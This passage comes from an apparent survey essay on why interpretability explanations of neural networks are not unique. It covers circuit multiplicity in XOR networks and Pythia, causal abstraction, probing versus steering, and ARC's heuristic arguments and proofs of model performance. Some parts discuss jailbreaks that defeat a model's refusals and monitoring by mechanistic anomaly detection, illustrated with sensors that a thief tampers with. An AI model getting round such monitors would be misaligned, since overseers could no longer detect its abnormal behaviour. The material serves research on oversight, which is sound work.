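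The other strategy starts with a candidate algorithm, such as "check whether at least one input is 1, check that not both are, and combine the results". The researcher looks for the neurons that carry out each step. She runs the network on two inputs, takes the activations from the second run that supposedly hold one step's result, copies them into the first run, and lets it finish. She makes the same swap in the algorithm. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For the same XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to assign an algorithm's steps to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

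As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

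These totals overstate the disagreement. For one circuit in a second XOR network, the paper lists all 24 valid interpretations. In two of them, a first-layer neuron p is 1 when at least one input is 0, and another, q, is 1 only when both inputs are 0. They differ over a second-layer neuron, which computes "p or q" in one and copies p in the other. These gates give different results only if p is 0 and q is 1, which never happens because p is 1 whenever q is. The 24 interpretations fall into six groups of four, and within a group they agree on the value of every neuron for every input.

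A researcher could separate the members of a group by setting p and q directly, as she did with A and B. The network's response to p = 0 and q = 1 is a fact about the network, but someone who wants to know how it computes XOR may not care about a state it never enters. Critics of interventional Shapley values object for the same reason when the calculation evaluates a model on inputs that cannot occur.

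Other differences are only notational. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had valid placements in this second network. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both are." Another is "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is." These two formulas are equivalent step by step, and they use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas are related in the same way. If researchers agree to ignore such relabelling, two algorithms remain, and one repeats a check that the other makes once.

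Even when the network, the behaviour and the test are the same, more than one explanation can pass. The step "at least one input is 1" can be placed in either of two first-layer neurons, and the interchange test gives both placements a perfect score. This is a real difference in where the explanations locate the step.

### When the translation does the algorithm's work

Every interchange test needs a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps, called an alignment map. Méloux and colleagues allowed only simple maps, in which each step belongs to particular neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered maps of any complexity and proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. *Causal abstraction*, the theory behind the test, relates a network to a simpler algorithm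 through matching interventions. Its definition does not require the map to be simple, so without further assumptions it is trivial to satisfy.

The XOR case roughly shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer's activations are different for each of the four inputs. A flexible enough map can act as a lookup table that identifies the input from the activations and gives the correct result of each step of the algorithm. Some swaps create combinations of results that no input produces, such as "both inputs are 1" together with "neither input is 1". The map can match each of these combinations to any activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The network then passes the test even though the map computes the steps that the explanation attributes to the network.

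Most researchers use linear maps because they hypothesize that networks encode features linearly, roughly as directions among the activations. With this restriction the test can fail again, because a given network may have no suitable direction for one of the algorithm's steps. Passing is therefore informative, but only if the hypothesis is right. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy once researchers give up linearity. Restricting the maps also doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since the simple maps in the XOR experiment still left 159 placements.

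This complicates premise 3, that the application decides which assumptions are acceptable. Someone who plans to monitor a model with a linear probe has a practical reason to consider only linear maps, because she couldn't use any others. But for someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs, linearity is a hypothesis about the network, and it needs evidence because her purpose can't make it true.

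### Seventy-five circuits in five language models

Networks that compute a single logic gate might be a special case. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models whose training data are public, at five sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task, each model received a sequence of unrelated words whose beginning was repeated at the end, and had to give the word that came next the first time. The researchers sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition with words from all four bands. For each of the five conditions, they drew three samples of words and extracted one circuit per sample from each model, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in all.

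The circuits consisted of connections between a model's components. These components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and blocks that process each position separately. The search algorithm, ACDC, tests one connection at a time. It replaces the activation that the connection carries with the one from a scrambled prompt, and removes the connection if the output hardly changes. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy in its own condition. Ablating only a circuit's connections left an accuracy of at most 0.44% in every model.

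In the largest model, circuits from the same frequency band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections they share, divided by the number that occur in either. This averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Three searches within one band had only 21% to 27% of their connections in common. A researcher with one circuit per band would not see this variation, and might conclude that the model copies rare words in one way and common words in another. Despite their differences, each circuit did about as well on the other samples from its band as on its own.

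Further tests gave little support for separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections specific to one band to those shared by all five conditions. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81% as large as the gain on that band in the smallest model, and 97% as large in the largest. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions accounted for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. When the team replaced internal activations for words from one band with those for words from another, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time in these models.

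A negative result like this could mean that the methods cannot detect separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components, and ran the same analysis, which detected the difference. They also repeated the main comparisons on a subject-verb agreement task and got similar results.

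ACDC's procedure helps to explain why the circuits differ in these models, which have up to 80,581 connections. If two connections can stand in for each other, as in the case of A and B, the algorithm can remove either one but not both, and a small difference between samples of words can decide which one it keeps.

Whether two of these circuits contradict each other depends on what researchers claim for them. Both can be right if the claim is only that each circuit's connections are enough for copying. If the claim is that each circuit includes all the connections the model uses, at least one must be incomplete. The circuits largely agree, however, on how the model copies. Earlier research had found that language models copy with two kinds of attention head. The first kind records which word came before each word, and the second uses these records to find the earlier occurrence of the current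 word and copy what followed it. In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of the second kind belong to the part that the circuits from every condition share. A researcher who explains copying in terms of these heads could therefore give the same explanation whichever circuit she had found.

That conclusion applies only to explanations at the level of components. The study did not test for differences between positions in the text or between features inside a component, and it could have missed a circuit's advantage on its own band if that advantage was only about one to three percentage points. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a paper on circuits and regulation that is separate from the SHAP study with a similar title, reports that its circuits for one behaviour were not interchangeable.

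### Different networks that behave alike

Two networks can also behave alike after learning different ways to do the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add numbers as on a clock face, where five hours after nine is two. Some networks represented numbers as points on a circle and added their angles. Others found the midpoint between the two numbers' points and computed the sum from its position. Small changes in the architecture or training settings could determine which method a network learned, and some networks ran several procedures in parallel.

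He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured such differences more systematically in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They asked how many components are enough to determine a network's answer. To test a set of components, they ran the network on one input but replaced the set's activations with those from a second input that called for a different answer. They counted the set as sufficient if the network then gave the second input's answer more than 90% of the time.

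He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether the number of ones in a sequence so far was odd. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running state. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest sufficient set of hidden units had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They then compared GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with five models of the same architecture that others had trained from different random starting points. All six were at least 98.9% accurate at completing a sentence about two people with the right name. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads for this task, and each of the others needed two.

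Like the Rashomon effect, these differences count against the model assumption but do not support the strong reading. He and colleagues tested all subsets of the 14 most influential heads in each of the six language models, and found only one smallest set that carried the answer in each. For the five models that needed two heads, they also checked all 10,296 possible pairs, and only one pair in each model was sufficient.

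In the two-pathway network, this test can identify a single circuit where ablation passes several. Suppose X is 1 and the researcher replaces A's value with the 0 it would have if X were 0. B is still 1, so the output stays 1 and {A} fails. {B} fails for the same reason, and only {A, B} always changes the output. The replacement test therefore requires the circuit to include the backup pathway, whereas under ablation that pathway creates an additional circuit that passes.

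Uniqueness of this kind still depends on the threshold, and the reported size of a circuit partly does too. With a threshold of 95% instead of 90%, some of the five models needed three heads and others needed two. In one of them, the smallest sufficient set at 95% went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

He and colleagues also tested claims that do not assume a unique circuit. Finding one set of three heads that is enough proves that at most three are needed, even if other sets of three would also work. Proving that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set. In seven newer language models, they tested 223 claims that a given number of heads is enough and established 220 of them, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took between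 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

### Weak tests and redundant networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why an explanation may not be unique. One is *underspecification*, a weakness of the test in which researchers ask too few questions, or allow too wide a range of explanations, to narrow the candidates to one. The other is *overdetermination*, where the network has redundant mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour.

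Weak tests are why the interpretations of the XOR circuit could disagree about a combination that never occurs, and why any algorithm can fit any network if the map between them is unrestricted. They can also make circuits look better than they are. Many studies test a circuit with all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the search removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points in the largest Pythia model. More sets of connections will pass such a test than would pass one that keeps only the selected connections.

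The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the activation, just as a Shapley calculation depends on the value that replaces a missing feature. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used zeros instead of activations from a scrambled prompt, accuracy in the three largest models fell almost to chance. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that the two kinds of ablation gave completely different results for the same neurons. Two researchers who ablate in different ways are therefore applying different tests, and their disagreement falls under the weak reading.

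Several circuits can also pass the same test because the test tolerates some error. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the number of connections, and 40 connections have more than a trillion subsets. With so many subsets, some very different ones will have almost the same total effect on the output. If the model's answer scores clearly above the alternatives, these small differences do not change it. A more exact comparison of outputs could distinguish some of these circuits, so not all of the multiplicity is due to backup mechanisms.

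*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that, for circuits made of neurons, alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The argument above might suggest the opposite, since a larger margin hides larger differences. The finding doesn't contradict the proof, which shows only that alternatives exist. But together they suggest that network size alone isn't enough to infer how many circuits a behaviour has.

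Redundancy is a harder problem than a weak test because it can leave a tie that no further experiment can break. Suppose a network has three nodes, A, B and C, that each copy X, and its output is the value that at least two of them hold. Replacing the values of any two nodes changes the output, but replacing only one does not. {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} are then all correct answers to the question "Which is the smallest set of nodes that carries the output?" This is true even for a researcher who knows everything about the network, so better methods cannot remove this case of the strong reading.

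She could instead ask which circuit reproduces the network's response to every intervention on its nodes, and the only answer would be {A, B, C}. This is a different question, and its answer is longer. The extra length doesn't matter in a network with three nodes, but in a language model with tens of thousands of connections, a complete account of the redundancy may be too long for anyone to understand. Whether a researcher needs that account depends on what she plans to do with the explanation.

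## Reading, steering and editing a model require explanations of different strength

A researcher can detect that a language model is about to refuse a request without knowing much about how it represents refusal, but she needs to know more to change what the model does. Reading a model means detecting a property in its activations, usually with a probe. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, to push its outputs towards a property such as politeness. Editing means changing one thing the model has learned, such as the city where it places the Eiffel Tower, without changing anything else.

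Joshi and colleagues propose that reading, steering and editing a model tolerate different amounts of ambiguity. They treat a description of a layer as a list of coordinates, ideally one per concept. For each use, they specify the largest equivalence class of descriptions that would suffice.

| Use | Class | Differences between descriptions that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | affine | any reversible linear mixing of the coordinates, plus a constant |
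| Steering | blockwise | mixing among related concepts, but not between groups of them |
| Knowledge editing | elementwise | only the order and scale of the coordinates |

The top row follows from how a linear probe works. The probe compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold. If someone mixes the coordinates linearly, a probe with suitably changed weights gives every input the same score as before. The other two rows are less certain. Joshi and colleagues write only that different tasks "may" need different strengths, and they leave open which class is the weakest that is enough for reliable steering or editing in practice.

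### A description that is good enough to read from

Suppose a layer holds two concepts as the numbers a and b. The pair (s, d), where s = a + b and d = a − b, contains the same information as (a, b). A probe can recover a from the new pair as ½s + ½d, so either description is enough if the goal is only to read a.

The new description is riskier for someone who wants to change the model. Since a = (s + d)/2 and b = (s − d)/2, changes to s and d have these effects:

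| Change | Effect on a | Effect on b |
|---|---|---|
| add 1 to s | +½ | +½ |
| add 1 to d | +½ | −½ |
| add 1 to both | +1 | 0 |

A user might notice that s tends to be high when a is high, label s "a", and add 1 to it. She would get half the change she wanted in a and an equal, unwanted change in b. She can change a alone by adding 1 to both s and d, but only if she knows how they combine a and b. An elementwise description gives her the separate concepts directly.

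If a is politeness and b is formality, the mistake may not matter, because the two belong to one block of related concepts and a user who wants more courteous business letters may be glad to raise both. But knowing the right block is not quite enough for steering, since adding 1 to d would make the letters more polite and less formal. The user also needs a direction within the block, which she might find by trying several. If a is sentiment and b is topic, adding 1 to s makes a review more positive but also changes its subject, which few users would want.

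Common training methods do not rule out such mixtures. An autoencoder converts activations into coordinates and then reconstructs the activations from them. Joshi and colleagues point out that mixing the coordinates in any reversible way, then undoing the mixing before the reconstruction, leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. Sparse autoencoders, which many interpretability researchers use, are also trained to keep few coordinates active. This excludes some mixtures but may still leave more than one description.

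### Reading and steering in language models

The vector that reads a concept can differ from the vector that changes it. Suppose a model represents two concepts, a and b, with the coordinates a + b and b. A probe reads a by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Raising a by 1 without changing b requires adding (1, 0). Adding the probe's weights instead would raise a by 2 and lower b by 1.

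Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the same direction is best for both reading and steering in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They constructed a range of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment. The range began with the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the property, and later directions increasingly corrected for variation among texts with the same label, much as the probe above corrects for b. To compare steering fairly, they chose strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In every model, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference in averages than the best direction for reading was. The two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

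Sadeghi and Becker also carried directions from one model to another with a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs. This fits the proposed table, because the map preserved more of what a probe needs than of what steering needs. However, the result is only a tendency, because nine of the 12 pairs were inconclusive by criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance.

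Some concepts that a probe can read may not be steerable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in a model but not aligned with its output, so adding the corresponding direction has no effect.

Steering can also work despite an ambiguity that the table does not mention. If later layers ignore some component of the activations, one can add any amount of it to a steering vector without changing the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this to prove that infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent, as long as the later layers respond approximately linearly. When they steered two models towards five traits, adding random perpendicular directions to the steering vectors changed the measured trait by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and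 0.13 in the other, which they count as negligible. In one case, two extraction methods gave sentiment vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54), yet the outputs hardly differed. The outputs would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, so this comparison is informative only if both vectors steered the model.

Someone who only wants more positive reviews from a model can use any steering vector that works. But if she claims that the model represents sentiment along that vector, she has to rule out the alternatives. Joshi and colleagues call a successful steering vector a "control handle" and require more evidence for the claim that it corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation.

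### Three levels of causal question

The table of uses covers how finely an explanation must separate concepts. To classify the evidence that supports an explanation, Joshi and colleagues use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which divides causal questions into association, intervention and counterfactual. They apply it below to their refusal example, in which a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

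| Level | Question | What a positive result licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | One can decode refusal from this layer. | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it. |
| Intervention | Does setting the activations to another value change the refusal rate? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the result extends to new jailbreaks. |
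| Counterfactual | For one prompt that jailbroke the model, which change in activations would have caused a refusal? | In this run, that change would have caused a refusal. | The same change would work for other inputs. |

Evidence at one level does not establish claims at a higher one. A probe can succeed on activations that the model does not use, for instance if another concept in an earlier layer influences both those activations and the refusal. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) states more generally that each step up requires strictly stronger assumptions or data.

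The levels also suit different uses. A company that wants an alarm when its model is about to comply with a harmful request needs only an association that holds for the requests it receives. To make the model refuse more often, the company needs to know the effect of an intervention. An investigator who asks whether a particular safeguard would have prevented a particular harmful answer is asking a counterfactual question.

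Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual requires a model of what stays fixed when the change occurs. Ordinary interventions on activations, such as rerunning the prompt with changed activations, do not supply one. They list as an open question when an intervention and a counterfactual give the same answer. If the question is about setting an activation to an exact number, in a network that always gives the same output for the same prompt, it is hard to see what a rerun would miss. Questions about concepts are harder, because a question such as "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" does not specify which activations would have been different, or by how much.

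An explanation can separate concepts finely and still rest on only associational evidence. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which compare pairs of texts that differ in several concepts. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably recovers each varying concept separately, up to order and scale. This is the elementwise class listed for editing in the table. But the proof does not show that the model uses the recovered concepts in its computation, and an editor would still have to intervene on the model to find out.

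### Claims that sound stronger than their evidence

A user who wants to steer a model needs to know whether a published explanation is based on intervening on the activations or only on reading them, and the wording may not make this clear. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims about model internals from 50 papers and assigned each claim one level for its method and one for its language. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) used language that could suggest a higher level than the method supported. For 12.4% of the claims the gap was two levels, as when a paper describes a successful probe by saying the model "encodes" a concept.

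These figures are uncertain because language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set with human oversight, and the team had 43 of the claims checked against the original papers. Seven language models, including another run of Opus 4.5, then classified all the claims again. Their agreement on the level of the language was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement, which was below the 0.6 the team had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% depending on the model. The papers were not a random sample, and the classification ignored hedges, so "may encode" received the same level as "encodes". When the team treated 12 gaps that rested only on conventional phrases, such as "the circuit", as harmless, the share of claims with a gap fell to 47.0%.

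The paper also classifies "encodes", one of its most important words, inconsistently. Its codebook for annotators lists the word as counterfactual language, but its checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. By the checklist's standard, a probe result reported with "encodes" has no gap between claim and evidence. The study can therefore show that readers might take many claims to be stronger than they are, but not how often authors overstate their results. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

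Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, relied on human coding instead. One person coded ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed them in part. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section. But they saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details, which would rarely mention one. The two coders also agreed on how to code the disclosure of assumptions in only 57% of cases. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and do not claim to estimate how common the problem is.

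### Whether weaker explanations are only unfinished

Someone who believes a model has one correct explanation can accept the table of uses and still object to the conclusion. Joshi and colleagues say that elementwise identification is the strongest guarantee and includes the others. A user who has (a, b) can read a, steer a and b together, or edit either one. The description (s, d) would then be an incomplete version of (a, b) that is good enough for users who need only a weaker guarantee.

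The objection is right about the table. Premise 4 holds that no ranking of assumptions is valid for all applications, but these three classes are ranked in the same order for every user. The table shows that applications can differ in how much ambiguity they tolerate. Unlike the two tests of one-word rationales for "good, not bad", it gives no reason to think that the best explanation for one user would be wrong for another.

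The expense of gathering more evidence is a reason to stop at a weaker explanation, but it doesn't make that explanation as complete as a stronger one. To build the alarm, the company needs prompts labelled by whether the model refused. To find out what its candidate concepts do, it would also have to perturb activations in many experiments and pay people to interpret the outputs. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual guarantees "exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice". The extra evidence would improve the alarm only if it helped the alarm work on new kinds of request. The company can reasonably regard its explanation as finished for that purpose, and its critic can reasonably reply that there is more to know about the model.

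Sometimes the extra evidence is unavailable. Joshi and colleagues explain that if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, a method can recover their combination but not either concept separately. Someone who can write new texts may be able to vary one without the other, but an auditor with only a fixed set of records cannot. This does not refute the view that a model has one correct explanation, because a correct description that separates the two concepts may exist even if the auditor has no way to find it.

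The reply is stronger if the network does not represent the concepts separately. A network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) notes that steering along one concept's direction then inevitably disturbs others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues more broadly that concepts cannot be separated without loss in realistic settings. If that is true of a network, no description of it can give every human concept its own independently adjustable coordinate, so further work could not turn a weaker description into an elementwise one. There could still be a single correct account of how the concepts overlap, but it would not let an editor change one concept without affecting others.

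Even where a stronger description exists, it may have to be longer. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, looked for a direction good for both reading and steering by training probes using only directions to which the model's later layers respond strongly. These probes improved median steering performance by 17% to 118% over ordinary probes, depending on the model, but concept-detection accuracy fell by 3%. One direction can therefore serve both uses fairly well, but someone who only reads the model would still prefer the ordinary probe. The objector can answer that a full explanation should include both directions.

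Two directions would not be enough. Shafran and Geva found that the later layers respond mainly to a small set of directions, which changes with the context. The direction that best promotes a concept also changes, and a direction that promotes it in one context can suppress it in another. An explanation for every user would have to include which directions work in which contexts, and for a large language model it might become as unmanageable as a complete account of redundant circuits.

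## Users who need a guarantee and users who can accept an estimate

Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer whenever two of its components, A and B, fire on the same input, and each fires on 10% of inputs. An engineer deciding how many people should review the answers wants to know how often they will be harmful. She knows of no connection between A and B, so she treats them as independent and estimates the rate as 10% of 10%, or 1%. An official may approve the model only if the rate is certain to stay below 6%. He can't rule out that A and B never fire together, or that they always do, so he can prove only that the rate is between 0 and 10%.

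Both the engineer and the official are being reasonable. A range of 0 to 10% would be little use to the engineer for planning, and if the official adopted her 1%, he might approve a model that is harmful ten times as often. Both start from the same description of the model, which leaves out how A and B are related, but they are justified in making different assumptions about that relationship. They differ in how much error they can tolerate, whereas reading, steering and editing differ in how finely an explanation must separate concepts.

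### Estimates that stand until someone finds a correlation

Christiano, Neyman and Xu call the engineer's rule the presumption of independence (*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, 2022). The rule is to estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B) when you have estimates of P(A) and P(B) but know nothing about how A and B are related, and to revise that estimate if you later notice a relation. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend.

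Their main example comes from number theory. A random whole number up to N has roughly a 1/ln N chance of being prime, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by 2. This suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs, which nobody has proved. But the two events are related, because if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning also predicts infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1, but observing that one of any two consecutive numbers is even overturns that estimate, since it leaves 2 and 3 as the only pair.

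The engineer's 1% estimate can be revised in the same way. Suppose a colleague notices that a phrase found in 2% of inputs always makes both A and B fire. On the remaining 98% of inputs, each component must fire about 8.2% of the time. If the engineer assumes independence on those inputs, her new estimate is 2% + 0.98 × (8.2%)², or about 2.7%. Her purpose only allowed her to rely on independence before anyone had checked it; whether A and B are actually independent depends on the model and its inputs.

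Christiano and colleagues call a deduction of this kind a heuristic argument, and they compare it with proof to make the idea precise. A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof, and gives no verdict on the statement if the proof fails. They want a *heuristic estimator*, which would take a statement and a set of arguments and always return a best guess. It needs a set because a later argument can overturn an earlier one, whereas a single valid proof is conclusive. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted. Their best attempt sometimes gave a negative estimate for the average of a squared number, which cannot be negative.

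The engineer could instead run the model on a thousand inputs and count the harmful answers. Christiano and colleagues grant that sampling can be more convincing than a heuristic argument, because it cannot miss a correlation. But the count would not explain the rate of harmful answers, and it would reveal little about a harm that occurs once in a billion inputs. A heuristic argument might still give an estimate for a harm that rare.

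Users of heuristic arguments also need to consider who supplies them. Suppose a quantity is the sum of ten terms, each either +1 or −1, and an estimator counts every unknown term as 0. If four terms are +1 and six are −1, the true sum is −2. Someone who reveals only the four positive terms moves the estimate from 0 to +4 using only true statements. Christiano and colleagues show that letting two opponents take turns presenting arguments does not always solve this problem. A valid proof is safe whoever supplies it, so the official has a further reason to ask for one if the developer is making the case.

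### Explanations that only a machine reads

ARC wanted heuristic arguments partly for *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which means noticing when a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates this with a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Scientists who don't know the rules have two sensors on the grid and train a model to predict the readings. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of time steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often.

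The reason is a glider, a pattern of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid. According to a simple heuristic argument, the pattern arises by chance with probability about 0.004%, its path is usually clear, and it then sets off one sensor and, 100 steps later, the other. This raises the estimate from 0.0001% to about 0.004%, which is still too low but much closer. When the sensors next fire in this order, a program can check whether the five cells appeared and whether anything was in their way, without anyone having to understand what a glider is. If the check fails, something else set off the sensors.

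Mark Xu, an ARC researcher who worked with Christiano and Neyman on formalising the presumption of independence, described the intended use in an interview with Daniel Filan. Two sensors watch a diamond. In training, both nearly always report the diamond because it is there, but occasionally one reports it by mistake. An explanation of the training data can assume that the sensors are never both wrong at once and lose perhaps one part in a thousand of its accuracy. If someone then steals the diamond and tampers with both sensors, the explanation fails completely on that input. When an assumption barely reduces accuracy on average but makes the explanation fail on a particular input, that is a sign that the input is abnormal.

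This method requires more than one acceptable explanation of the training data. ARC proposes to search for *any* argument that explains most of the training behaviour but not the new case, and to raise an alarm if one exists. A more complete explanation that allowed for simultaneous errors would be less useful here, because it would also explain the tampering, and a detector that used only that explanation would not raise an alarm.

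Such explanations also need not be readable. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers a simple fact about GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, such as a correlation between the words "happy" and "smile". A heuristic argument for this fact might need up to 175 billion parameters. No human could understand it, but a computer might be able to search for it while the model is being trained. An argument that long is hardly simpler than the model, so premise 1 does not strictly cover it, but anyone who relies on it still assumes that the correlations it leaves out do not matter. An automatic alarm could use such an argument, but it would be worthless to the clinician who wants to know why a patient's score is 0.9.

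This is not yet a working method. ARC called finding the explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk, and Xu told Filan that the approach would most likely yield nothing. A simple detector will also raise false alarms, for example when an AI system protects the diamond by building a wall, which it never did in training.

### Proofs that understanding makes shorter

The official needs an argument in which every step holds. One way to get a proof without understanding the model is to run it on every possible input and count the results. For a model that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this method.

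Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether an explanation of a model's mechanism could shorten the proof of a lower bound on its accuracy, meaning a figure that the true accuracy cannot fall below. They used very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to output the largest of several numbers.

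Understanding how a model works can shorten the proof. In a simplified case, a researcher believes that the model gives most of its weight to the largest number and copies it. She can check how much weight the smaller number in each pair could take, using 64² = 4,096 checks, and then work out how much this could harm the answer. This is much shorter than running the model 17 million times. But she has to assume the worst about everything her explanation leaves out, so the accuracy she can guarantee may be well below the model's true accuracy. If her explanation is wrong and the smaller numbers often take a lot of weight, her guarantee will still be true but too weak to be useful.

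Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives more efficient proofs, and that the tightness of the bound can serve as a grade for how faithful the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* presents the method as a general test for explanations of mechanisms, however they were produced. A program takes the model's parameters and the explanation, and returns a bound on performance. A good explanation gives a tight bound with little computation. The paper also points to later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

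The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Suppose an explanation leaves out a hundred small terms, each of which shifts the output up or down by 0.01 in no pattern that anyone can describe briefly. A prover must allow for all of them shifting it the same way, for a total of 1. Someone who assumes the terms are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative expects them to mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.1. In a deeper network, the prover's allowance can grow from step to step until the bound is uninformative. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with typical-case heuristic ones. That would help the engineer, but the official would no longer have a proof.

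The evidence comes from single-layer networks on a toy task, and Gross and colleagues could not significantly shorten one part of the proof. They also report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. The results therefore support the claim that understanding and short proofs are linked in a simple case, but they do not show that this approach can produce useful guarantees for a large model.

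### What a simple explanation is worth to a decision maker

A guarantee of 95% accuracy is about an average, so it does not rule out a disastrous answer to the one input that some users care about most. In *Explaining Models*, Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025) proved how much this matters when a user sees only a simple substitute for the true model.

In their setting, the true model f turns inputs into outputs but is too complicated for the decision maker to understand. She receives an explanation from a class of simple models with a fixed, finite number of coefficients, such as straight lines. The method that produces the explanation must leave any model already in the class unchanged. It must also be linear, so that the explanation of a mixture of two models is the same mixture of their explanations. Yang and colleagues count SHAP among these methods. The decision maker then chooses one action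 for all inputs, and wants it to do well under every model that fits the explanation.

If she cares about her average payoff, an explanation by ordinary least squares, which minimises the average squared error, is as good as knowing f. She can even act as if the explanation were the true model. The result has three conditions:

- The class of simple models includes constants.
- Her payoff is separable, which means that for each action it is a fixed amount plus a weighted sum of the inputs plus a weighted sum of the outputs.
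- The fit uses the same distribution of inputs as her average payoff.

When the class includes constants, the errors of a least-squares fit average to zero, so the explanation has the same average output as f. With a separable payoff, that average is the only property of f that affects her decision.

If a user cares about her payoff on the worst input, an explanation of this kind is no better than having none. This holds even if her payoff is not separable, as long as the payoff of each action depends on a single number computed from the output. It also requires that she can't rule out any bounded function as the true model, apart from some mathematical oddities. Then, for any explanation, any output, and all but finitely many inputs, some model fits the explanation and gives that output on that input. A richer class of simple models does not help as long as the number of coefficients is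 finite.

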